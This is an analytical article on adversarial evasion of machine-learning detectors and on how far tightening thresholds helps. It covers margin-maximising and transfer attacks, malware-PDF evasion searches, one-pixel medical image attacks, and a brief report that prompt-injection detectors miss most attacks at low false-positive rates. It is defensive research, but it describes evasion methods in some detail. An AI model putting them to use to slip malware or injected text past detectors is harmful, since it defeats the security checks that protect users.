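| Attack | Change, digits | Change, photographs | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.073 | 0.82 | 95% | 71% |
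| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1.13 | 1% | 5% |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 40 | 0.214 | 2.86 | not reported | not reported |

OptMargin defeated the vote with smaller changes than the κ = 40 attack makes, but its inputs may still fail against a stricter threshold. Surviving random noise depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, while surviving a stricter threshold depends on its score margin. OptMargin's objective doesn't require much score margin at the input itself.

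The decision boundary around an OptMargin input also differs from the boundary around a benign one. He et al. measured the distance from each input to the boundary in many random directions and trained another classifier on these distances. It distinguished OptMargin inputs from benign ones with 90.4% accuracy.

### Does more margin help an attack transfer?

An attacker with a surrogate can measure the margin only on the surrogate. Suppose that in the linear example the real detector has weights (3, 4) and the surrogate has weights (4.8, 1.4), both with a threshold of 10. The input scores 14.6 on the surrogate, so a change of just over 0.92 brings it below the threshold there. On the real detector, the changed input still scores about 12.3, above the threshold. An attacker who uses the full budget of 2 in the same direction lowers the real score to 8 and evades detection.

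With full knowledge, the same budget would have lowered the score to 6. On the target, a linear attack built on a surrogate achieves a score drop of

ε‖w‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights. Here cos θ is 0.8, so the drop is 8 instead of 10. If the lists were at right angles, no amount of margin on the surrogate would help.

Demontis and colleagues reached a more general version of this result. In their analysis, transfer depends on how steep the target's score is, how well the two models' gradients align, and how much the surrogate's loss varies when its training data change. The loss of simpler surrogates tends to vary less, so they work better. Demontis and colleagues also say it is widely accepted that high-confidence attacks transfer better. They used only such attacks for that reason, so their experiments do not test the claim.

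Carlini and Wagner tested whether increasing the margin, κ, helps adversarial examples transfer to another model. They trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of a dataset, attacked one, and tried the resulting examples on the other. The success rate on the second classifier rose roughly linearly with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second classifier used defensive distillation, reaching that rate took κ = 40. But the attack has no fixed limit on how much it changes the input, and a higher κ also means a larger change, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the margin from the effect of the larger change.

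*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared objectives for attacks that aim for a particular wrong label and are limited in how much they can change the input. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the margin rose quickly and then levelled off. A margin of 6 over a single rival class gives the wanted label a probability of about 99.8%, so the loss is close to zero and its gradient almost vanishes. An objective that just raises the wanted logit kept increasing the margin, and its attacks transferred from one image network to another much more often. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy also kept the margin growing and improved transfer. This is good evidence that a larger margin helps attacks transfer, although changing the objective can also change the direction of the attack.

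Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, report what looks like a counterexample in malware detection. They attacked a surrogate, a neural network that imitated a random forest, and compared two methods for raising its loss within a limit on the change to each feature. FGSM takes one full-size step, while PGD takes ten smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time. PGD is normally the stronger attack on the model it is built for. On the random forest, however, FGSM's success rate peaked at 52.9% and PGD's at 45.2%. They conclude that PGD had overfitted the surrogate.

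Overfitting is plausible, but the evidence for it here is weak. The surrogate was only 74% accurate, compared with 88% for the target. PGD's changes were also about 21% smaller in straight-line distance, so FGSM may have done better partly because it changed the inputs more. The published figures do not fit the overfitting explanation well either. Dividing each success rate on the target by the matching transfer score gives a success rate on the surrogate of about 66% for both methods at every budget, but an attack that had overfitted the surrogate should have succeeded more often on it. Alevcan and colleagues did not report the margins.

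A much larger test covers 60 detectors of deepfakes, which are images of people that AI has generated or altered. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured each margin in logits from the detector's own threshold. They compared AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 1. At a threshold of 0.5, this version aims for a probability of "fake" below about 0.27. Both attacks had the same limit on the change to each pixel, and both succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detectors they were built for.

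On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average, and the attack with the margin (κ = 1) succeeded 19.5% of the time. When Mamede and colleagues let the attacker pick the best surrogate for each image, excluding any that shared the target's network design or its full set of manipulated training images, the rates rose to 29.7% and 62.6%. The κ = 1 attack also had to work on randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the image, so its higher success rates can't be attributed to the margin alone. Using a surrogate with the same pretraining as the target raised the κ = 1 attack's success rate by about 21 percentage points, more than the 12-point difference between the two attacks' average rates.

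## How many false positives does it cost to hold each attack off?

A stricter threshold also flags every benign input whose score lies between the new threshold and the old one. The number of extra false positives therefore depends on how benign scores are distributed, and it is easiest to calculate in a model where both score distributions are known.

Suppose that benign scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and malicious scores follow one with mean 4. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can lower the score of any malicious input by up to A = 2. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.977. The error rates are then:

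FPR(t) = 1 − Φ(t)

FNR without an attack = Φ(t − 4)

FNR under attack = Φ(t + A − 4)

The last formula holds because an attacker who can lower a score by 2 will get any input with an original score below t + 2 past the detector.

This is the usual model of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of stimulus apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulae for the theory's measures, including d′, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Here d′ is 4 without an attack, and an attack that uses the whole budget reduces it to 2.

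A drop of 2 is large but not absurd. Joyce and colleagues found that the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.9912 to 0.9066 on PDFs that antivirus products had missed. In the normal model, this area equals Φ(d′/√2), so the fall corresponds to a decrease in d′ from about 3.4 to 1.9.

### Three thresholds

| Threshold t | FPR | False alarms per million benign inputs | FNR, no attack | FNR, boundary-crossing attack built for t = 2.33 | FNR, rebuilt or margin-maximising attack |
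|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 4.7% | 63% | 63% |
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 22,750 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 37% | 371,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 4.7% |

At t = 2.33, both kinds of attack succeed on the 63% of malicious inputs that originally scored below 4.33. The boundary-crossing inputs score just under 2.33, so if the defender lowers the threshold to 2.0, the detector flags them all, and only the 2.3% of malicious inputs that originally scored below 2.0 still pass. But an attacker who rebuilds the inputs for the new threshold, or who used the whole budget from the start, still gets half of the malicious inputs through.

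Suppose the detector receives a million benign inputs and a thousand malicious ones. Lowering t from 2.33 to 2.0 adds about 12,850 false alarms. Against stale attacks, it catches 606 more malicious inputs, with about 21 added false alarms for each. Against the other attackers, it catches 129 more, with about 99 added false alarms for each. Lowering t further, from 2.0 to 0.33, catches another 453 of the other attackers' inputs, with about 770 added false alarms for each.

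The defender can catch stale attacks without lowering the threshold as far as 2.0. If all the altered inputs score within 0.01 of the old threshold, lowering it to t = 2.32 is enough to catch them and adds about 270 false alarms.

### The threshold must fall by the whole score drop

Let t be the threshold before the attack and t′ the threshold that would restore the old FNR. Before the attack, a malicious input passed if it scored below t. Under attack, it passes if its original score was below t′ + A. These two shares are equal when t′ + A = t, so

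t′ = t − A.

This argument holds whether or not the scores are normally distributed, as long as the attacker can lower every malicious score by the same amount. If the drop varies and A is the largest possible drop, a threshold of t − A still keeps the FNR at or below its old value.

The additional false positives are the benign inputs that score at least t − A but less than t. In the model, these are Φ(2.33) − Φ(0.33), or about 36%, of benign inputs. A defender with real data can count the benign validation scores in that interval.

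The false positive rate (FPR) rises steeply because the threshold moves from the thin tail of the benign distribution towards its peak. Starting from an FPR of 1%, cancelling a drop of 0.5 raises the FPR to 3.4%, cancelling a drop of 1 raises it to 9.2%, and cancelling a drop of 1.5 raises it to 20%.

Many defenders have a fixed limit on false alarms, so they can't lower the threshold much. In this example, raising the limit from 1% to 2% lets the threshold fall only to 2.05, which reduces the FNR under attack from 63% to 52%.

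### When is this cheap?

Cancelling the attack adds few false positives if few benign inputs score in the range the threshold has to cross. The next table varies the distance between the two means. In every row, A is 2 and the defender holds the FNR at 4.7% before and during the attack.

| Distance between means | t before | False alarms per million before | t during attack | False alarms per million during attack |
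|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 91,800 | −0.67 | 749,000 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 9,900 | 0.33 | 371,000 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 430 | 1.33 | 91,800 |
| 6 | 4.33 | 7 | 2.33 | 9,900 |
| 8 | 6.33 | fewer than 1 | 4.33 | 7 |

With a distance of 8, the defender can cancel the attack with almost no extra false positives, but with a distance of 3, the detector would have to flag three quarters of all benign inputs to do so. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a more general bound from earlier work, in which the error under attack also rises as the two class distributions get closer.

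When a detector's scores bunch near 0 and 1, a stricter threshold adds few false positives only if the attacker cannot get malicious inputs across the gap. The bunching can come from the scale alone. In the original model, with means 4 apart, the formula 1/(1 + e^(8 − 4s)) converts each score s into the probability that the input is malicious, assuming equal numbers of both classes. About 90% of benign inputs then score below 0.05 and about 90% of malicious ones above 0.95, so a histogram would show a wide and nearly empty middle. But when the attack lowers the average malicious score from 4 to 2, the corresponding probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.5. To restore the old FNR, the defender would have to flag everything above a probability of about 0.001, and the FPR would again be 37%.

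*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to override a language model's instructions. On two of the test sets, one detector, ProtectAI-v2, gave benign documents such high scores that keeping the FPR to 1% required a threshold of 1.0, the highest score possible. At that threshold, the detector missed 98.3% of the attacks in one set and 99.3% in the other.

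### Choosing the threshold by expected cost

Restoring the old FNR is a natural aim, but it may not be a sensible one. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost of an operating point. With p for the base rate, c_FN for the cost of missing a malicious input and c_FP for the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per input is

p · c_FN · FNR(t) + (1 − p) · c_FP · FPR(t).

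The best t minimises this sum. On an ROC curve, the best point is where the curve has the slope

K = (1 − p)c_FP / (p · c_FN).

In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, benign inputs outnumber malicious ones by five to one. If both errors are equally bad, K is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, K is 1/5, and the best point lies further along the curve, where the detector flags more benign and malicious inputs.

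In the normal model there is an exact answer. At the best threshold, a tiny reduction in t saves as much on missed inputs as it adds in false alarms. This happens when the malicious bell curve is K times as high as the benign one at t. If D is the distance between the means, the ratio of their heights is e^(Dt − D²/2), and solving for t gives

t = D/2 + (ln K)/D.

If every malicious input comes from an attacker who uses the full score drop, D − A replaces D:

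t = (D − A)/2 + (ln K)/(D − A).

The table applies both formulas to D = 4 and A = 2, with a thousand benign inputs for every malicious one.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | K | Best t, no attack | Best t under attack | FPR under attack | FNR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 267 | 3.7 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 4.8% | 37% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.58 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% |
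| 10 | 100 | 3.15 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% |

The second row is the running example. If a miss is as bad as about 267 false alarms, the best threshold before the attack is 2.33. Under attack, the best threshold falls to 1.66, which is still much less strict than the 0.33 needed to restore the old FNR. Counting each false alarm as 1, the total loss under attack for the million benign and thousand malicious inputs is about 178,000 if the defender leaves t at 2.33, 146,000 at 1.66, and 383,000 at 0.33. Switching the detector off would give a loss of 267,000, so restoring the old FNR is worse than having no detector.

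In the last row, the attack makes the best threshold *less* strict. Attacked inputs score around 2, where benign inputs are so much more common that catching the malicious ones isn't worth the false alarms. The attack has this effect on the threshold whenever ln K is greater than D(D − A)/2, which here means that a miss is less than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

The base rate and the costs affect the best threshold only through K. If attacks become a tenth as common and the costs stay the same, the best threshold changes exactly as it would if the cost of a miss fell to a tenth. If only some malicious inputs come from capable attackers, the best threshold lies between the two values in the table.

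Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated the expected cost of using a detector much like one from a 1998 evaluation for the US military, with 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 network sessions. They assumed that ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. Of the detector's five operating points, the one with the lowest expected cost had a false alarm rate of 0.015% and caught 72% of intrusions. They also found that it would be cheaper to disregard the detector and treat every session as an intrusion if more than about 0.7% of sessions were intrusions, and cheaper never to respond if fewer than about 7 in 100 million were.

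In Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, the attacker does not shift scores. Instead, a share β of attacks gets past the detector at any threshold, so a detection rate of P becomes P(1 − β). The defender then chooses the best point on this worsened ROC curve. At a fixed base rate, and with no change to false alarms, this multiplies K by 1/(1 − β). If half of all attacks are undetectable, the best threshold in the running example rises from 2.33 to 2.50, because a lower threshold can catch only the other half. A defender therefore needs to know whether evasive inputs score a little below the threshold or far below anything it could reach. (Cárdenas and colleagues also let the attacker vary how often to attack, which can push the threshold the other way.)

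### Theorems about Gaussian data

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) study a close relative of this model in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. Their model has two classes whose features follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with equal spread in every direction. They look for the classifier that makes the fewest errors when an attacker can move any input, from either class, by a straight-line distance of up to ε.

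Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier, however complicated, some linear classifier does at least as well both with and without the attack. The proof relies on how much a region's share of a Gaussian population grows when its boundary is pushed outwards by ε. Among regions that start with the same share, those with a flat boundary gain the least. The linear classifier's weights are fixed, so a defender in this setting can do no better than move its threshold.

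The second step finds that threshold. An attack that moves each class by ε towards the other leaves an ordinary classification problem with the means 2ε closer together. In the notation above, the best threshold is

t = D/2 + (ln K)/(D − 2ε).

With D = 4 and K = 10, the best threshold is 2.58 without an attack and 3.15 under the two-sided attack with ε = 1. The one-sided attack with A = 2 leaves the same distance between the means as the two-sided attack, but its best threshold is 2.15. This is exactly 1 lower because the one-sided attack shifts the midpoint between the means from 2 to 1, while the two-sided attack leaves it at 2.

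If K = 1, the two-sided attack does not move the best threshold. For a spam or malware filter, though, a one-sided attack is usually the better model of evasion, because people rarely try to get their benign files flagged. In that model the best threshold falls from 2 to 1, so the filter should lower its threshold when an attack begins.

When one class is rarer, applying the two-sided theorem moves the threshold so that the classifier misses more of the rare class. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, derive the rare class's error rates. One of their examples has two features, class means at 1 and −1 on each, an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5, and one class five times as common as the other. By their formulas, the classifier with the fewest errors on unaltered data misses about 45% of the rare class under attack. The classifier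 with the fewest errors under attack misses about 67% of the rare class but makes fewer errors on the common class.

Cho and colleagues saw the same pattern in photographs. On imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, gave better overall accuracy under attack than ordinary training but worse accuracy on the rare classes. Malicious inputs are usually the rare class, so a defender who minimises total errors under attack may end up with a detector that misses more of them. Giving misses more weight in K counteracts this.

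Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, instead adjust the attack used in training, giving the rare class a larger perturbation budget and the common class a smaller one. This moves the boundary back towards the common class. The one-sided model is the extreme case, with a budget of zero for benign inputs.

The classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack can lose much less accuracy on unaltered data than an FPR of 37% would imply, but it may still make many errors under attack. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) compares the classifier that makes the fewest errors under a two-sided attack with the one that makes the fewest on unaltered data. When the classes are equally common and ε is small, the first classifier's loss of accuracy on unaltered data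 is at most proportional to ε², and it shrinks quickly towards zero as the classes move apart. With D = 4 and ε = 1, the two classifiers are identical, so no accuracy is lost on unaltered data, but the error rate still rises from 2.3% to 15.9% under attack.

If some features are noisier than others, the defender may need to change the weights as well as the threshold. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives the best weights for equally common classes, which are the weights that would be best without an attack if every feature had a certain amount of extra variance. These weights make the detector rely less on features that are weak but very precise. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Javanmard and Mehrabi showed in 2024 that if the data depend on only a few underlying factors,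 one classifier can be nearly optimal both with and without an attack.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes the requirement by letting a classifier fail on a small share of the changes within the budget. The problem again reduces to two Gaussians with closer means, but the means shift by less than ε. The relaxed requirement suits random disturbances better than evasion, because an attacker will look for the changes on which the classifier fails.

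### Uneven score drops and real score distributions

In the running model, an attack lowers every malicious input's score by the same amount, but real attacks work much better on some inputs than on others. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested one attack on 100 prompts against a classifier that flags unsafe text. The attack lowered the scores of 47 prompts from above the 0.5 threshold to below it. Two had already scored below 0.5, and the other 51 stayed at or above it.

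Restoring the old FNR can require even more false positives when the attack lowers some scores more than others. Suppose the attacker can lower half of the malicious scores by 1 and the other half by 3, so the average drop is still 2. At t = 2.33, the FNR under attack is 58%, slightly lower than when every score drops by 2. But to bring it back to 4.7%, the defender has to lower t to −0.31, where the FPR is 62% instead of the 37% needed for the uniform drop. Nearly all the malicious inputs that still pass at that threshold are ones whose scores fell by 3. A defender who knows only the average drop will therefore underestimate the FPR needed to restore the old FNR.

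Real scores are not normally distributed either, and the benign tail matters most because defenders usually want a low FPR. In the running model, an FPR of 0.1% requires t = 3.09, and the detector misses 18% of malicious inputs without any attack. If 1% of benign inputs are unusual and have the same score distribution as malicious ones, an FPR of 0.1% requires t = 5.28, and the detector misses 90%. A sample of a few hundred benign files would contain only a handful of the unusual ones, so the defender could easily overlook the problem before choosing a threshold.

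The formulas also assume that the defender knows both distributions, but a real detector has to learn from examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that even in a simple data model, a classifier can need far more training examples to withstand attacks than to be accurate on unaltered data, whatever the training method.

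## What happened in experiments when the threshold was tightened?

In 2017, Dang and colleagues lowered the thresholds of PDFrate and Hidost and attacked both detectors using 500 malicious PDFs. For each PDF, they ran three automated searches for an altered version that passed the detector and still worked as malware. Each search could submit at most 2,500 versions of a file to the detector.

All three searches change the file at random. The simplest makes a long series of changes, submits the last version in which the malware still works, and starts again from the original if the detector flags that version. Dang and colleagues' search also uses only the detector's pass-or-fail verdict, but it estimates how many more random changes each version needs to pass and how many would break the malware, then continues from the most promising versions. The third search, from *Automatically Evading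 Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), uses the detector's score and keeps changing the working versions that score lowest.

The table gives the share of the 500 files for which each search succeeded.

| Detector | Default threshold | Stricter threshold | Dang and colleagues' search | Xu and colleagues' search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | 0.5 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
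| PDFrate | 0.5 | 0.35 | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Hidost | 0 | −0.75 | 62% | 50% | 8% |

At the default thresholds, with no limit on queries, the search by Dang and colleagues succeeded for all 500 files against both detectors, as did the random search. At a tighter PDFrate threshold of 0.40, their search succeeded for 68% of the files.

Every search in these experiments ran against the stricter threshold from the start. Attacks built against the original threshold would probably have done worse. Xu and colleagues did not vary the threshold, and their search stops as soon as a working version scores below the default. In one of their examples, adding pages from a benign PDF lowered a file's PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43. A threshold of 0.40 would catch that file, but an attacker who knew about the change could keep adding content.

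Surprisingly, the search that could see scores did worse than one that could not. Dang and colleagues suggest that their search gains from also measuring how close the malware is to breaking, which the detector's score does not show. They also put the rival search at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues had saved successful series of changes and tried them on other files, but Dang and colleagues switched this off so that every search treated each file separately.

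### Was it the threshold or the query limit?

Dang and colleagues introduced the limit of 2,500 queries at the same time as they tightened the thresholds. Their figures for the random search allow a rough estimate of each change's effect, because that search starts over after every failure.

At PDFrate's default threshold of 0.5, the random search needed an average of 1,048 attempts per file, and each attempt used one query to the detector. If every attempt on every file had a 1 in 1,048 chance of success, a limit of 2,500 queries would have stopped the search before it succeeded for about 9% of the files, even at the default threshold. The search failed for 9% of the files at 0.45, so the query limit alone could explain that result.

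It cannot explain the result at 0.35. A success rate of 5% within 2,500 queries implies about one success in 49,000 attempts, so the random search needed roughly 47 times as many attempts after the threshold was lowered by 0.15. For Hidost, the search averaged about 1,550 attempts per success at the default threshold, and the 8% success rate at −0.75 implies about 30,000, or 19 times as many. These multiples are approximate because some files are harder to disguise than others.

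Attackers therefore needed many more queries to evade the classifier at the stricter threshold, and many attacks failed because they reached the query limit first. An email provider that blocks accounts after repeated malicious attachments could get a similar benefit. A provider could not count on this benefit if attackers can copy its detector and run it on their own computers, because they could let the search run for longer.

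The experiment does not show whether the remaining 65% of files could have passed PDFrate at 0.35 with more queries. Some files can pass at even stricter thresholds. In *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, a talk given the year after his work with Xu and Qi, Evans (2017) showed evasive files that their search had found with PDFrate's threshold at 0.25, but he gave no success rate.

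An attacker with many files to disguise can also do less searching per file by reusing changes that worked on earlier ones. Against PDFrate at its default threshold, Xu and colleagues needed only 72 different series of changes to produce evasive versions of all 500 files. One series, which just inserted a single page, worked on 155 files. A limit on queries per file is much less of an obstacle if the changes that worked on one file are a good first guess for the next. Nobody has reported how many of the 72 series would still work at a threshold of 0.35.

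### What did the stricter threshold cost?

Dang and colleagues did not measure the false positive rate at any of their stricter thresholds. They could have measured it on a sample of benign PDFs without running an attack, since evasion attacks do not alter benign files.

They relied instead on a report by PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou, that moving the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 has a negligible effect on accuracy, because most files score close to 0 or 1. Smutz and Stavrou had introduced the detector in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (2012), where it classified well over 99% of files correctly. Their later paper, *When a Tree Falls* (2016), found that PDFrate's trees agreed strongly about the vast majority of PDFs from a real network, which supports the explanation that most scores are close to 0 or 1.

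If few benign files score between 0.35 and 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.35 is worthwhile because it adds few false alarms. However, a negligible change in accuracy can accompany a large relative increase in false alarms. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 benign files and 5,000 malicious ones, and a stricter threshold increases the number of false alarms from 100 to 200. Accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, but analysts have twice as many false alarms to investigate.

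An earlier attack on PDFrate had less encouraging results. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked the version then running on a public website. They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training set, 97 of which scored 1. They could change only 68 of the 202 features, which they did by inserting dummy content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts.

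Their simplest method made a malicious file's features as similar as possible to those of a benign file. They tried this with 30 different benign files, used their own imitation of PDFrate to pick the best result, and submitted only that result to the website. They also ran the 2013 gradient attack, with its mimicry term, on a surrogate classifier. Both methods continue past a score of 0.5.

Depending on the method and on how much the attacker knew, the median score fell to between 0.28 and 0.42. The lowest median came from an attacker who imitated benign files and knew PDFrate's training data and type of classifier. At least half of those files would have passed at a threshold of 0.35, even though nobody had rebuilt them for that threshold. Dang and colleagues' search had a success rate of only 35% at the same threshold, with up to 2,500 queries per file. Šrndić and Laskov knew most of PDFrate's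 features and exploited a weakness in how it reads files, so the results are not a clean comparison of two kinds of attack, but they do show that a threshold which defeats one practical attack can fail against another.

Šrndić and Laskov also measured how high the false positive rate (FPR) would have to be to catch their attack files. They combined the 100 attack files with 1,051 benign ones and plotted ROC curves. Detection fell sharply at FPRs below 0.5%. They reported that their strongest attack caused an FPR of 7%, or about 74 of the benign files, presumably at the threshold needed to catch all of its files.

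This does not necessarily contradict the claim about thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8. Some of the attack files may have scored below 0.2, where benign files are much more common. The benign sample is also small, so an FPR of 0.5% is only about five files.

### A single pixel in a medical image

Thresholds matter similarly in medical imaging, where an attacker might want to hide a sign of disease. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked a neural network that detects dividing cells in microscope images of breast tissue. The network gives each image a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the image is more likely to contain dividing cells.

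The researchers limited the attack to one pixel in an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and searched for the position and colour that would move the score furthest. This is a margin-maximising attack with a very small budget. They did not move the threshold, but reported how many scores passed a moderate cut-off and how many passed an extreme one.

The one-pixel attack to hide dividing cells started with 5,343 images that the network scored at 0.9 or higher. The search stalled immediately on 1,594 of them. On the other 3,749, it brought the score below 0.5 in 91% of cases and below 0.05 in 24%. If the stalled searches count as failures, the shares are 64% and 17%. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would therefore have stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks, but 895 images would still have evaded detection.

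Korpihalkola and colleagues also attacked in the opposite direction, trying to make normal tissue look like it contained dividing cells. The search stalled on all but 205 of 80,725 images. They write that 173 of the 205, or 84%, ended with scores above 0.5, and that none passed 0.95. The count of 173 is inconsistent with the median score they report after the attack, 0.31. Their statistics would fit much better if 173 were the number that stayed *below* 0.5. Either way, the attack raised no more than about 0.2% of the normal images above 0.5.

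The absence of scores above 0.95 is consistent with the highest score the researchers report, 0.86. A hospital could block all of these false alarms by flagging only images that score at least 0.95, which is a *less* strict threshold in the sense used here, but it would miss real cases. Before the attack, the median score of the 3,749 images with dividing cells was 0.96. Many of them must have scored below 0.95, even though the researchers had selected them for their high scores.

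### Malware detectors with a fixed false positive rate

A threshold of 0.35 can be strict for one detector and lenient for another, so recent malware studies often choose a false positive rate (FPR) first and then set each detector's threshold to produce that rate on benign files. A higher permitted FPR means a stricter threshold.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested AdvDA, a Windows malware detector, at FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. AdvDA converts each program into an image, which a neural network then classifies. To keep up with changes in malware, its operators retrain it every month on a fixed collection of older files and 500 labelled recent ones. Li and colleagues did this for five successive months in 2024, each time testing the detector on the following month's malware.

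The experiments used two attacks. PGD used full knowledge of the model to change the image's pixels directly, within a small limit for each pixel. The result did not have to be a working program. MalGuise altered the program itself by rerouting some of its function calls through added code. It used only the detector's score and stopped as soon as the score fell below the threshold.

PGD evaded the original AdvDA every time, in every month and at all three FPRs, so allowing four times as many false positives did not help the defender. MalGuise succeeded only 13% of the time on average. Li and colleagues think this is because its changes affect only small parts of the image, to which this network is not very sensitive. To check their copy of MalGuise, they tested it on MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time at an FPR of 1%.

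The threshold did make a difference once AdvDA had some resistance to PGD. Li and colleagues trained several versions of the detector on attacked files. The least resistant of those trained against PGD was trained only on attacked versions of the recent files, with changes limited to 2/255 of the pixel range. PGD attacks within the same limit evaded it 40% of the time at an FPR of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. The more resistant versions had average evasion rates of 2–5% under this attack, so better training reduced evasion more than raising the FPR from 0.5% to 2% did.

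A stronger attack removed most of the benefit. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255, it evaded the least resistant version of the classifier almost every time. At an FPR of 2%, it still evaded a version that had also been trained on older files attacked with the smaller limit 70% of the time.

These results are roughly what we would expect from the score drop, A. If an attack can lower nearly every malicious score far below the strictest threshold available, moving between thresholds has almost no effect. If the training has reduced the score drop to about the size of the gap between thresholds, a stricter threshold can catch many of the attacked files. Li and colleagues did not report the score drops, so this explanation remains untested.

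### Which files should count?

An evasion rate usually means the share of detected malware that gets through after an attack. This definition makes sense because no attack is needed for malware that already gets through. However, it means two detectors with different thresholds may be tested on different files, and a detector that catches very little malware can look highly secure.

In a made-up example, two detectors scan the same 100 malicious files. Detector A flags 90 of them, and detector B flags only the 30 most obvious, all of which A also flags.

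| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 90 | 30 |
| Flagged before, but evade after the attack | 18 | 3 |
| Evasion rate on the detector's own catches | 20% | 10% |
| Still flagged under attack | 72 | 27 |
| Evade, out of the 30 files that both flagged | 1 | 3 |
| Evasion rate on those 30 files | 3% | 10% |

Under attack, A catches far more malware than B, and it also does better on the 30 files that both flagged. B seems twice as secure when each classifier is judged only on the files it caught, but 17 of A's 18 failures are files that B never caught.

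Li and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking every detector on the same files. For each month and each FPR, they attack only the malware that all nine detectors flag at their respective thresholds, and they calculate each detector's evasion rate as a share of those files.

The common set can be small, because the weakest detector largely determines which files it includes. It ranged from 54 to 541 files. Its malware is also unusually easy to recognise, so the evasion rates may be too low for malware in general. Li and colleagues report the ordinary detection rate as well, because the common set can't be used to measure how much malware a detector misses before any attack.

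The results for MalGuise show why both numbers are necessary. The last column of the table below is the detection rate multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. It is probably too optimistic, since it applies the evasion rate from the easily recognised files to all the malware each detector caught.

| Version of AdvDA | Malware flagged, no attack | MalGuise evasion rate, common set | Malware flagged under attack, estimate |
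|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3% | 12.9% | 61% |
| Trained on attacked recent malware | 70.0% | 5.1% | 66% |
| Trained on attacked old and recent malware | 31.3% | 3.2% | 30% |

The third version has the lowest evasion rate but catches less than half as much malware as either of the others.

The same problem can arise when one detector is tested at several thresholds. A stricter threshold flags more malware, and the added borderline files are often the easiest to push back below it. These files can raise the evasion rate even though the detector catches more malware both with and without an attack.

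Li and colleagues draw a new common set for each FPR, so their rates of 40%, 27% and 18% come from different files. In September, for example, the set grew from 54 files at an FPR of 0.5% to 317 at 2%. If the added files were easier to disguise, as seems likely, a comparison on the original files would have shown a larger benefit from the stricter threshold.

Dang and colleagues' test avoids this problem. Its 500 PDFs are an early example of a common set, because Xu and colleagues had selected them from files that both PDFrate and Hidost flagged at their default thresholds. A file flagged at one threshold is also flagged at any lower one, so all 500 remained valid targets throughout the test.

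But because of how the samples were selected, the test at −0.75 does not show how many more undisguised malicious PDFs Hidost would have caught at the stricter threshold. Xu and colleagues had 1,384 working malicious PDFs to choose from at that stage. PDFrate flagged 1,378 of them, while Hidost flagged only 502 and missed the other 882. The test may therefore have understated one benefit of lowering Hidost's threshold, and it also left out the additional false positives.

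### Thirty-seven systems at the same false positive rate

Commercial malware detectors usually have several stages, and the threshold at one stage can affect how much work reaches the next. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built 37 versions of such a system and tuned the final threshold of each to a false positive rate of about 1%.

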